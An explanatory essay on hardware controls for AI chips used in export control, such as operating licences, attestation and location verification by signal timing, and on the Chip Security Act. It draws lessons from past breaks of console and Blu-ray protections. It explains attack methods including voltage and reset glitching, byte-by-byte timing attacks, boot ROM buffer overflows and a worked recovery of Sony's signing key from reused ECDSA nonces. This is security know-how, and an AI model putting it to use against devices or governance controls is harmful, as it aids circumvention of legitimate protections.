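# Lessons from DRM and game console security for AI chip governance

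## Controls built into AI chips and why their owners may attack them

An on-chip governance mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) that verifies or limits how or where the chip is used, or who uses it. Most of the interest in these mechanisms comes from export control. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get them through. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that over 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Officials lose most of their control over a chip once it has shipped. A chip that could prove its location, or that stopped working when a permission ran out, would let them keep enforcing the restrictions after the sale.

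Makers of consumer electronics have worked on a similar problem for decades. They use digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts what buyers can do with the content or devices they hold. For example, a games console runs only software that its maker has approved, and a Blu-ray player decrypts films only under the film industry's conditions. The security researcher Chris Rohlf, among others, has compared AI chip controls with DRM.

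Most computer security protects a machine's owner from attackers elsewhere on the network, but the controls in game consoles and AI chips have to withstand attacks by the owner. The owner has the device in a living room or data centre and can open it, measure its power draw, attach probes to its circuit board and keep trying. If an attempt ruins the unit, the owner can buy another. The maker has to get the design right before shipping, while attackers have the product's whole life to find a mistake. A mistake can also lead to a class break, which is a single discovery that defeats every unit of the product, rather than an attack that must be repeated on each one.

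The two fields differ mainly in the money involved. A console owner may want to run homemade programs or copied games. A company that cannot legally buy AI chips has far more to gain and may have government support.

### From power-on to running software

Nearly all of these controls rest on the same few parts, which are easiest to see by following one device as it starts.

The boot ROM is the first code the processor runs when it powers on. The manufacturer fixes this code in the silicon, so no update can replace it. This prevents the owner from rewriting it, but also makes any error in it permanent in every unit already sold. The boot ROM usually serves as the root of trust, the part of the system that the designers assume to be sound and on which every later check depends.

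The boot ROM then loads the next piece of software from ordinary storage, which the owner can rewrite. Before running that software, the boot ROM checks its digital signature. The maker computes a signature for each piece of genuine software using a secret number called a signing key. The device holds only a matching public number, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. If the owner alters even one bit of the software, the check fails and the device stops. Software that passes checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system and the applications. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. An owner who gets past one link controls everything that loads after it. This can be possible even when the code has no flaw. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs the chip's power, clock or reset signal so that the processor skips or miscalculates a step, ideally the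 signature comparison.

Devices store permanent information in fuses, which are microscopic switches that the maker can burn and nobody can restore. Makers use them to record which public key the boot ROM should accept, to disable the test ports used in the factory, and to count software versions. Without that count, an owner could reinstall an old release that has a valid signature but a known vulnerability.

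The signing key never leaves the maker's premises, but a device key is a secret stored in a player or chip, which uses it to decrypt content or prove its identity. A chip also uses its device key for attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. During start-up, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. A remote verifier later sends a fresh random number, and the chip uses its device key to sign that number together with the record. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. But an owner who copies the device key out of the chip can use any laptop to produce the same statement while the chip runs other software. The maker's remedy is revocation, which excludes the compromised key from future use, but the maker must first find out which key leaked.

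### What CNAS proposed

The fullest early plan for using these parts on AI chips is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The plan has two main components.

One control built into AI chips is verification, which lets another party check a user's claims about what a chip is doing, such as how much computation went into a training run or which dataset the run used. The check relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Because the signed report on the training run comes from this protected area, the verifier can believe it without seeing the user's data or model. A regulator could learn that a run had crossed a reporting threshold without learning anything else about it.

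The other component is the operating licence, a periodically renewed permission that a chip needs to keep working. CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would check that the firmware is genuine and current and, where the rules require one, that the chip holds a valid licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check fails, the module would block the chip. The licence issuer could then enforce the rules by not renewing the licence of an owner who turns out to have bought smuggled chips or who refuses a required verification. The module could also force owners to install security fixes. This works only if the issuer's signing key stays secret and the owner cannot turn back the clock or counter that measures the licence period, or cut the module's control over the rest of the chip.

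Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, according to CNAS. It notes that iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and some multiplayer games use them to combat cheating. These examples are good evidence that the functions can be built, but weaker evidence that they would withstand attacks by a chip's owner, since Google is protecting its own machines from others and a cheating player has a small budget. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions are "not typically designed to defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access".

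How much hardening a chip needs therefore depends on who will hold it, and CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to cheat, and ordinary commercial security may be enough. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner might cheat but has strong reason to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner does not care about being caught, so only the chip's own security can prevent cheating.

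CNAS suggests a similar progression for the rollout. A firmware update could deliver early operating licences to exported chips, as an extra precaution for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be tamper-evident chips, on which physical interference leaves marks an inspector can find. These help only where inspectors can visit. Full tamper-proofing would reduce the need for visits, and some later designs aim for it with redundant off-switches or enclosures that respond to intrusion. CNAS estimated that development would take between 18 months and four years, given serious effort from leading firms. Had that effort begun on publication in January 2024, it would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. CNAS also wanted government red-teaming, bug bounties and a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips, because it believed nobody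 should rely on the mechanisms until skilled people had attacked them.

### Finding a chip by timing its answers

Location verification requires much less of a chip than an operating licence does, and it has come much closer to becoming law. In the best-developed method, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its device key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives one millisecond after the challenge was sent, the chip cannot be more than about 100 kilometres away. Cable detours, router queues and signing time can only make the chip look farther away than it is. Using several servers narrows down the area where the chip could be.

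Fist told reporters that the method would locate chips at the level of a country, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Even a precise location would not show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

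*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes critics' argument that an owner could fake the answer using virtual private networks, proxies and artificial delays, especially if the owner is a state that controls its own networks. These tricks have limited use against timing checks because each of them adds time. They do work where servers are sparse. If the nearest server were in Tokyo, a chip in southern China could wait a little before answering and pass for one in Singapore. If there is a trusted server in Singapore, something nearby has to answer within a few milliseconds and sign with that chip's device key. A smuggler could arrange this only by copying the key out of the chip and leaving the copy in Singapore. The scheme is therefore about as strong as the chip's ability to keep its key secret from whoever holds the chip.

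A chip's failure to respond does not prove that it has been diverted. CSIS notes that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that large cloud companies rarely run every chip they own. Cost is a smaller obstacle. CSIS gives estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 trusted servers, which does not exist yet, compared with more than $500 million to design one leading-edge AI chip.

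CSET nonetheless favoured timed signals. Jacob Feldgoise, one of three researchers behind its study, told Tavenner that they had judged five families of methods, from video inspections to satellite positioning, by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise claims only that the method would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, and says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

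### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

The Chip Security Act would make this an obligation. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight members of the House introduced their own version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The original text gave exporters 180 days to add location verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser, according to the quotations in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It allows a year and counts software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". Any one of these is enough, and the Commerce Department chooses which. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists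 the options as inspections of facilities, attestations by companies (statements by people, not cryptographic attestations) and timed location signals. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without requiring any new function on a chip.

The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger measures and up to two more to impose them. It might never impose them, because the newer text says only that it "may" do so, while the 2025 text said "shall". If the bill is enacted this month, hardened mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. The drafters expected attacks and would require exporters to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof a mechanism.

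Lawmakers are trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 they moved to attach three measures on chip exports to the bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A spy scandal around Nvidia in November then strengthened support for the chip measures. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban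 Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" and expected the full package within days. An advocate of the measures still put the chance that at least a couple would pass at no more than 65% in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). As of 4 December the Act had not become law.

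The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor who has designed chips himself, said Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account. Although this is one legislator's recollection, and he supports the bill, other evidence supports his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

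Nvidia publicly distinguishes software features that customers choose from controls that the hardware imposes. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The next month, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* declared that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarizes the reasoning: users can turn off a software feature and its maker can patch it, but a flaw in a hard-wired control remains. The argument about patching is sound, since flaws in a chip's read-only boot code, for example, can't be patched. But user choice is a weakness for export control, because a feature that the owner can turn off does not restrain the owner.

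Nvidia has since shifted its position somewhat. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It uses server telemetry and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) explains that it also checks the integrity of chips cryptographically. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what happens to a provider that declines. Voltgrid News adds that the tool's attestation works only on the two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and that a well-resourced adversary could still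 make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. In CNAS's terms, Fleet Intelligence suits owners who want to show that they are complying.

Foster wanted to do more than track chips even before the Chip Security Act was introduced, when he told Reuters that he planned rules to keep chips without a valid export licence from booting. The Act does not include those rules, but he intends to bring them back in the new year with a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect.

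## How the boot checks of Xbox, Xbox 360, Nintendo Switch and Xbox One fared

Foster's rule against booting without a licence would put the decisive check at start-up, as console makers did. Microsoft built such a check for three successive consoles, and it knew how the first had failed by the time it built the second. The Nintendo Switch is also relevant because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made its processor.

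### Xbox (2001)

Microsoft sold the first Xbox below cost and made its money on games. It used one security system to stop owners from playing copied discs, running unlicensed programs or using the console as a cheap Linux computer. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, from the perspective of the hobbyists who put Linux on the machine.

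The Xbox's boot ROM held only 512 bytes. It would have been safest inside the processor, but Microsoft was using ordinary Intel processors, and custom ones would have cost far more. Microsoft put the code in a support chip instead. Every time the console started, the boot code and the decryption key inside it travelled unencrypted across the circuit board to the processor. Microsoft's engineers assumed that nobody could read such a fast connection, but Andrew Huang, a PhD student at MIT, used the university's hardware lab to build a device that could read it.

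After Huang published his findings, other people noticed that the integrity check was ineffective. To save space, Microsoft had made decryption double as the check. The boot ROM decrypted the next piece of software and compared only the last four bytes with an expected value. This can work if the cipher garbles everything that follows an altered byte. An early version of the boot code used the cipher RC5, which according to Steil behaves this way. The final version used RC4, which decrypts each byte independently, so an owner could change almost anything without affecting the last four bytes.

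Another late change, the switch from AMD to Intel processors, disabled the fallback. When the check failed, the boot code was supposed to halt the processor by running off the end of the address space. This halts an AMD processor, but an Intel processor continues from address zero, where an owner could place instructions. Microsoft had developed the console on AMD processors and apparently never repeated the test after switching.

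No update could correct any of this in consoles already sold. For new ones, Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished support chips and ordered a version with a new key and an added hash, a short fingerprint that should change whenever the software changes. Few bytes were left, so the engineers picked the Tiny Encryption Algorithm for its small size. A standard cryptography textbook warned against using it as a hash, because certain pairs of changes cancel out and leave the fingerprint the same. The Linux group extracted the new boot code two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. Microsoft decided not to pay for a third version. Steil thinks it would have made modchips (add-on chips that override the boot process) virtually impossible. That seems optimistic, since Microsoft still did not know in 2005 how the group had extracted the second version.

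The result was a class break, meaning that one attack worked on every console of a version, because they all shared the same boot code and key. Companies soon sold modchips that owners could fit within minutes. Later, owners could run Linux without opening the case by loading a doctored saved game from a USB stick. Microsoft could fix software over the internet, but owners reinstalled older releases. Microsoft then blocked two vulnerable programs, one after the other, but could not block a third because online games needed it.

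### Xbox 360 (2005)

Microsoft corrected most of these mistakes in the Xbox 360. It moved the boot ROM inside the processor, used fuses to stop owners from returning to old software, and added a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and decides which code may execute. The remaining weaknesses were narrower, and attackers needed more skill to find them. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor describe them in detail in *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards.

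The first was a bug in the hypervisor, which attackers originally exploited through the video game *King Kong*. Some owners installed hardware that made the bug easier to trigger, but the flaw was in software, and the hardware stopped working once Microsoft fixed the bug with an update.

The fuses were meant to make that repair permanent, but they failed because the console compared two authentication codes one byte at a time and stopped at the first difference. A longer comparison meant that more bytes of a guess were right, so an attacker could work out the code byte by byte. For a 16-byte code, this reduces the search from 256^16 possibilities to at most 16 × 256, or 4,096. An attacker could return a console to the vulnerable software within a day.

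The reset glitch used fault injection and did not depend on a software bug. Attackers sent a pulse to the processor's reset line that was too short to restart it but long enough to corrupt a calculation. If the pulse arrived while the processor was comparing fingerprints, the result read as zero, meaning "no differences", and the console started altered software. Attackers timed the pulse using diagnostic signals that the processor sent out during start-up. Microsoft removed the circuit-board traces that carried those signals, but attackers found other ways to time the pulse. The glitch finally stopped working when Microsoft added random delays, repeated the important checks, filtered the reset line inside the chip and turned off the diagnostic signals.

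The disc drive was the weakest part. It came from outside suppliers, and the console relied on it to determine whether a disc was genuine. Each console shared a unique key with its drive, but the first drives stored that key unencrypted in a separate memory chip and did not check their own firmware. Owners could copy the key, install firmware that accepted copied games, and pair the drive with the console again. Microsoft and its suppliers fixed successive weaknesses over several revisions. At one point they used a wire inside the chip package to prevent the firmware from being rewritten, and attackers cut the wire with a drill.

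The hardware attacks were all harder to spread than the saved-game attack on the first Xbox, because somebody had to open each console. But only discovering an attack took real expertise; after that, a repair shop could follow instructions. Unique keys gave little protection because one method of extracting them worked on every drive of a given model.

Most specialists consider the last Xbox 360 hardware revision secure against physical attacks, according to Harrison and colleagues, but that judgement does not cover software attacks. In October 2026, nearly 21 years after the console's launch, a developer called Grimdoomer released a software-only attack that gets past the hypervisor by exploiting delays in the mechanical hard drive, according to Rob's *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (2026). *Bad Avatar 1.3 verbessert den XBOX 360 Hack* (2026) reports that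 another exploit had become faster and more reliable a month earlier.

### Nintendo Switch (2017)

The Switch runs on Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. Its boot ROM includes a recovery mode, which factories use to load the first software and repair shops use to restore consoles that won't boot, over USB. Nvidia knew that owners could reach this mode and required a valid signature on every recovery command. The flaw was in code that runs before the signature check. When a connected computer requested a routine status report, the boot ROM copied as much data as the computer specified, even though the report was only two bytes long. The excess overwrote the chip's working memory with data the attacker chose, which the chip then ran as code.

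This error is a buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds in programming. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018), a report from the hobbyist group ReSwitched, describes it as especially damaging because the boot ROM had none of the usual protections that limit an overflow, probably to save space. According to NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, an attacker needs physical access to the USB port. Owners can therefore exploit the flaw, though remote criminals cannot.

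This was a class break. ReSwitched estimated that 14.8 million consoles had already shipped, according to Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018). A second hobbyist group, fail0verflow, reported in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* (April 2018) that the attack exposed every secret in the chip, including its cryptographic keys, and left nothing in storage for Nintendo's software to detect. On an AI chip, a flaw like this would let the owner copy the device key and forge attestations.

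Nvidia had provided for mistakes in the boot ROM. The chip can read small corrections from its fuses and apply them as it starts. But the factory burns a final fuse before a console goes on sale, which blocks any further access to the fuses that hold the corrections. This lock prevents owners from using corrections to rewrite the boot process, but it also meant that Nvidia could not correct the ROM this way on any console that had left the factory. Temkin proposed no remedy for those consoles and suggested only that buyers be told. For new chips, the factory could add a correction before burning the last fuse, or Nvidia could change the ROM itself.

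Fail0verflow also found the flaw independently and called it "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it". A third group was advertising a commercial product that seemed to rely on the same flaw or an equivalent one. Somebody leaked the flaw two days before fail0verflow's 90-day disclosure period ended. Finding such flaws is probably getting easier. Hackers reportedly used OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming tool, to help jailbreak the Switch 2 (Mirchandani, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*).

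### Xbox One (2013)

Microsoft assumed that the Xbox One's owner would attack every part of the circuit board, and it treated every exposed pin as a point of attack. Chen (2019), one of the console's security engineers, explained in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the main chip could not trust anything it read from flash storage, the hard drive or even working memory. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than the games it freed, so it did not try to stop people from cutting into the chip itself, which it reasoned would cost more than several video games.

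The Xbox One had a separate security processor inside its main chip that handled all the console's secrets, which the ordinary processor could never read. Its hypervisor ran games and system functions in separate compartments, each with its own memory encryption key. After a break, Microsoft could replace every layer of software except, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the security processor's boot ROM. Breaking one version did not give an attacker the keys to the next.

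In March 2026, more than 12 years after the launch, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to defeat that boot ROM. He briefly dropped the chip's supply voltage twice during start-up. The first drop made the processor skip the step that switches on memory protection. The second corrupted a copying operation so that the processor jumped to data he had supplied. Both happened before the chip had checked any signatures or derived any keys. He could then run his own code at every level and decrypt the firmware and games (Schneier on Security, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, 2026).

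Each fault worked only about 1% of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. If the two faults are independent, they succeed together once in 10,000 attempts on average (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, or about 63% for 10,000 attempts and 95% for 30,000.

Odds of one in 10,000 offer little protection when the console restarts unharmed after each failed attempt and a machine can keep trying. At one attempt per second, 30,000 attempts would take a little over eight hours. The hard part came earlier, when Gaasedelen had to build his own measuring equipment and make millions of trial runs to find the right timing. Anyone who repeats the attack can start from his results.

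Low odds of success protect a chip much better if the chip also limits the number of attempts. If a console disabled itself permanently after 100 failed starts, an attacker would have about a 1% chance of success on each console and should expect to ruin around a hundred of them for one success. The chip would have to record each failure before the attacker could cut the power. It would also need to distinguish attacks from a faulty power supply, or it would disable honest customers' consoles. Microsoft faced a similar problem with the first Xbox, which stayed on after a failed check because the cause might be a malfunction and the owner would need to see an error code.

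Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles. According to Pure Xbox (2026), the attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later One S or One X. Commenters on crtasm's Hacker News thread, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, suggested, based on the talk, that Microsoft had not finished debugging some of its anti-glitch circuits when it built the first units, and that it switched them on in later ones. If so, this is a class break for one hardware revision, and attackers still have to modify each console and repeat the faults on it.

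The design succeeded by Chen's economic test. TechSpot sees little practical threat to Microsoft, which had already moved on to newer consoles. But weak demand for a hack also helps explain the 12 years. Most of the console's games were available on PCs, and owners could register as developers to run homemade programs. One commenter in the thread recalled a Microsoft engineer saying that the company deliberately offered developer access to keep hobbyists from joining forces with pirates, as they had on the first Xbox. An exploit called Collateral Damage had already exposed decrypted games before 2026, although one of its developers wrote in the thread that it never compromised the host operating system.

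### Were the failures avoidable?

Harrison and colleagues argue that sound architecture and careful implementation would have prevented most of the attacks they reviewed. They sorted the attacks by the precaution the designers had missed, such as checking stored code or encrypting secrets before they leave a chip. Their example of a company getting both architecture and implementation right was the Xbox One, which had no known modchips when they wrote, before the 2026 break.

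The first Xbox fits this account very well. Consulting a textbook or repeating a test would have caught the useless check, the bad hash and the failure to halt. The Switch, which the account does not cover, fits too, since Nvidia needed only to limit the length of one reply. The Xbox 360's byte-by-byte comparison and unchecked drive firmware were also ordinary errors.

Harrison and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attestation. Many computers use a separate security chip, called a trusted platform module, to record what software the processor loads. Its designers assumed that the two chips would always restart together. Researchers showed that someone with access to the board could restart the security chip alone and give it a false record, which it would then sign. Harrison and colleagues attribute this to the security chip never verifying that it is communicating with a genuine processor.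 An AI chip with its security module on the same piece of silicon would be less exposed to this attack.

The attack on the Xbox One shows that one claim by Harrison and colleagues was too strong. They wrote that random delays, together with the removal of timing signals, make it "near impossible for attackers to create stable attacks". The Xbox One had random delays and no usable diagnostic signals, but Gaasedelen used its power consumption and storage traffic as substitutes, and his attack was stable enough to repeat.

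The broader thesis can still hold, because its authors count susceptibility to glitching as an implementation error and Microsoft's later hardware seems to have corrected it. But calling such errors "avoidable" then means much less. Microsoft expected this type of attack, hired capable people and built defences against it, yet still sold a vulnerable chip. More than 12 years passed before anyone publicly demonstrated the flaw. A regulator would have to decide whether to approve an AI chip before that kind of evidence existed. Careful design removes the errors that hobbyists find in weeks, but the only test so far for the remaining errors has been to let skilled people attack the finished chip.

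## How PlayStation 3 and Blu-ray lost their secret keys

Sony never put the PlayStation 3's signing keys in the console, but it still lost several of them because it made its signatures incorrectly, which let anyone who could read two signatures calculate the key that made them. Blu-ray players have a more ordinary weakness, since each one contains device keys that its owner can try to find.

### PlayStation 3 (2006)

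The hobbyist group fail0verflow, which later found the Switch flaw, explained Sony's mistakes at a hacker conference in December 2010. *Console Hacking 2010* (Bushing, Sven and colleagues, 2010) described the PlayStation 3 as having most of the protections the group knew of, including a hypervisor and a coprocessor with an isolated mode, in which it decrypted and checked software in memory that the main processor could not read.

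These protections did little to support one another. The hypervisor never checked whether the code it allowed to run was signed. A USB device called PSJailbreak could therefore make the console run copied games by attacking only the operating system's kernel. The isolated coprocessor was meant to hide Sony's programs, but it decrypted them for anyone who controlled the kernel.

The group got inside the isolated area using Sony's revocation list, which names software that consoles should refuse to run. The program that loaded the list relied on the length stated in the list, so an oversized list overwrote the program. The group could then read the program's secrets and use them to examine Sony's signatures. Nvidia made much the same programming error in the Switch's boot ROM.

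Sony used a standard signature scheme called ECDSA. The signer has a permanent signing key, d, and must pick a fresh random number, k, for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers. The first, r, comes from k through a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse. The second is

s = (z + r·d)/k mod n

where z is a fingerprint of the software and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Dividing by k means finding the number that gives back z + r·d, up to a multiple of n, when multiplied by k.

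An outsider who sees one signature has one equation with two unknowns, d and k. Each further signature adds an equation, but it also adds a new k, so the outsider never has enough equations. Sony used the same k every time. Since r depends only on k, it stayed the same too, and two signatures gave

s₁·k = z₁ + r·d  
s₂·k = z₂ + r·d

Subtracting the second line from the first removes d:

k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod n

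With k known, the first line gives the signing key:

d = (s₁·k − z₁)/r mod n

An example with small numbers shows how little work this takes. Let n = 23 and r = 9 (r is given here, not computed from a curve). One piece of software has the fingerprint z₁ = 4 and the signature value s₁ = 18, and another has z₂ = 11 and s₂ = 1. Then z₁ − z₂ = −7, which is the same as 16 mod 23, and s₁ − s₂ = 17. So 17 × k must leave 16 after division by 23, which gives k = 5, because 17 × 5 = 85 leaves 16. Next, s₁·k − z₁ = 90 − 4 = 86, which leaves 17 after division by 23. So 9 × d must also leave 17, which gives d = 7, because 9 × 7 = 63 leaves 17. Sony's numbers had dozens of digits, but a computer does the same arithmetic instantly.

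Fail0verflow could now sign software that no console could distinguish from Sony's own. The group had the keys for the kernel, software packages and the revocation list. It did not yet have the keys for the hypervisor or games, because it had not managed to read the programs that check their signatures.

The error was in Sony's signing process, so hardening the console could not have corrected it. A stronger console might have hidden the signatures for longer, but the first person to read two of them could still have recovered the key.

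The leak was also hard to repair. Sony could start signing new software correctly with a new key, but its consoles still had to run everything it had signed with the old one. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* judged that listing all the legitimate older software and rejecting the rest would be an enormous job, and expected hackers to add their own programs to the list. Nvidia could fix the Switch's flaw in new chips, but even new PlayStation 3s had to accept software signed with the old key. If the issuer of operating licences for AI chips made Sony's mistake, chip owners could write their own licences.

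### Why the PlayStation 3 lasted four years

Michael Steil, who wrote the account of the first Xbox, has also compared how long different devices survived. His figures in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) include these consoles:

| Console | Released | Time to first break | Purpose of the break, according to Steil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homemade programs |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homemade programs |
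| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homemade programs |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | about 4 years | Piracy, homemade programs |

Steil finds that consoles with better security generally took longer to hack, with two exceptions. The GameCube was weakly protected but went unhacked for a year because hackers were busy with the Xbox. The PlayStation 3 lasted far longer than the similarly protected Xbox 360, and Steil thinks this is because Sony let owners install Linux. Sony launched a slimmer model without that feature in September 2009, then removed it from older consoles with an update in April 2010. Owners who refused the update lost access to online services. Steil argues that nobody would ever have hacked the console if Sony had kept Linux.

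Steil, a guest in fail0verflow's talk, instead counted how long the PlayStation 3 had resisted hacking from the moment Sony closed the console. By that count, it lasted 12 months, the same as the Xbox 360. This roughly matches the 11 months between the release of the slim model and that of PSJailbreak, which went on sale in August 2010. The talk on the signing keys came about four months later.

Several readers of Steil's post replied that piracy had driven the hacking. They pointed out that companies sold modchips for $150 to people who wanted copied games, and one claimed that some of the supposed Linux enthusiasts also belonged to piracy groups. Felix Domke, who had hacked the Xbox 360, answered that people who want to run their own programs usually find the difficult flaws and that sellers exploit them afterwards. But he agreed that the attack on the Xbox 360's disc drive was for piracy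 and that Steil had left it out. Steil concedes that piracy seems to have been a key motive for PSJailbreak, which was a commercial product from the start.

The timing supports a modest version of Steil's claim. The hacker George Hotz published a partial attack on the hypervisor in January 2010, four months after the slim model appeared, and fail0verflow gave the loss of Linux as its reason. But the claim that an open PlayStation 3 would have survived indefinitely rests on a single console. Even while Sony allowed Linux, owners got around its ban on using the graphics chip from Linux, and Sony had to block the workaround. One commenter also noted that Hotz used the Linux feature to get in, so it helped attackers while giving them less reason to attack. An export-control agency can't offer smugglers a similar concession, because what they want from AI chips is what the agency forbids.

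### How Blu-ray discs unlock

The makers of Blu-ray expected to lose keys and planned for it. Their encryption system is the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which Blu-ray shared with HD DVD, a defunct rival format. The companies behind AACS include Intel, Sony and Disney, and their licensing body, AACS LA, issues the keys. Many players never go online, so everything a player needs has to be inside it or on the disc.

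AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012) sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a set of secret device keys into each player. Players may have unique sets or share one.
2. Each disc carries a media key block, which contains one secret, the media key, encrypted many times under different keys. The player finds an entry that its device keys can open and recovers the media key.
3. The media key unlocks the disc's title keys, and these decrypt the film.

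To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new media key block in which no entry works for that player's device keys. Discs pressed from then on will not play on the player, but older discs still will, because nobody can change what is already on them.

Doing this with a separate entry for each player would fill the disc. AACS has room for about two billion players, so the entries would take up more than 30 gigabytes, while a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds 25. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) solved this problem with the subset-difference scheme, which places the players at the ends of a branching tree. Each entry serves one group, which consists of all the players on one branch except those on a smaller branch within it. Each group has its own key, and a player can compute the keys for all the groups it belongs to and no others.

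Suppose there are eight players. AACS LA can exclude player 3 with one entry that covers the other seven. Excluding players 3 and 6 takes two entries, one for players 1, 2 and 4 and one for players 5, 7 and 8. Excluding two players can take up to three entries. If players 1 and 3 are excluded, for example, AACS LA needs one entry for player 2, one for player 4 and one for players 5–8.

Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, however many players exist. Naor and colleagues put the average at about 1.38r. Excluding 1,000 players takes at most 1,999 entries, or about 32 kilobytes at 16 bytes of encrypted key data each, which is a tiny fraction of a disc's capacity. Each player stores only a few hundred keys.

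### Finding out which key leaked

AACS LA can exclude a player only if it knows which player's keys leaked. *AACS* (2007), a series of blog posts from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes how attackers could make this difficult by keeping a player's device keys private and publishing only the title keys of particular films. Title keys reveal much less about their source than device keys, which identify the player they came from.

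An attacker might also run a website that returns the title keys for any disc data people send in. The designers of AACS anticipated this. AACS LA can submit a fake media key block that only half of all players can open and see whether the site succeeds. Each test rules out half of the remaining players, so about 31 tests would identify one player among two billion. The site could make this harder by holding keys from several players, giving false answers or accepting requests only from people its owner trusts.

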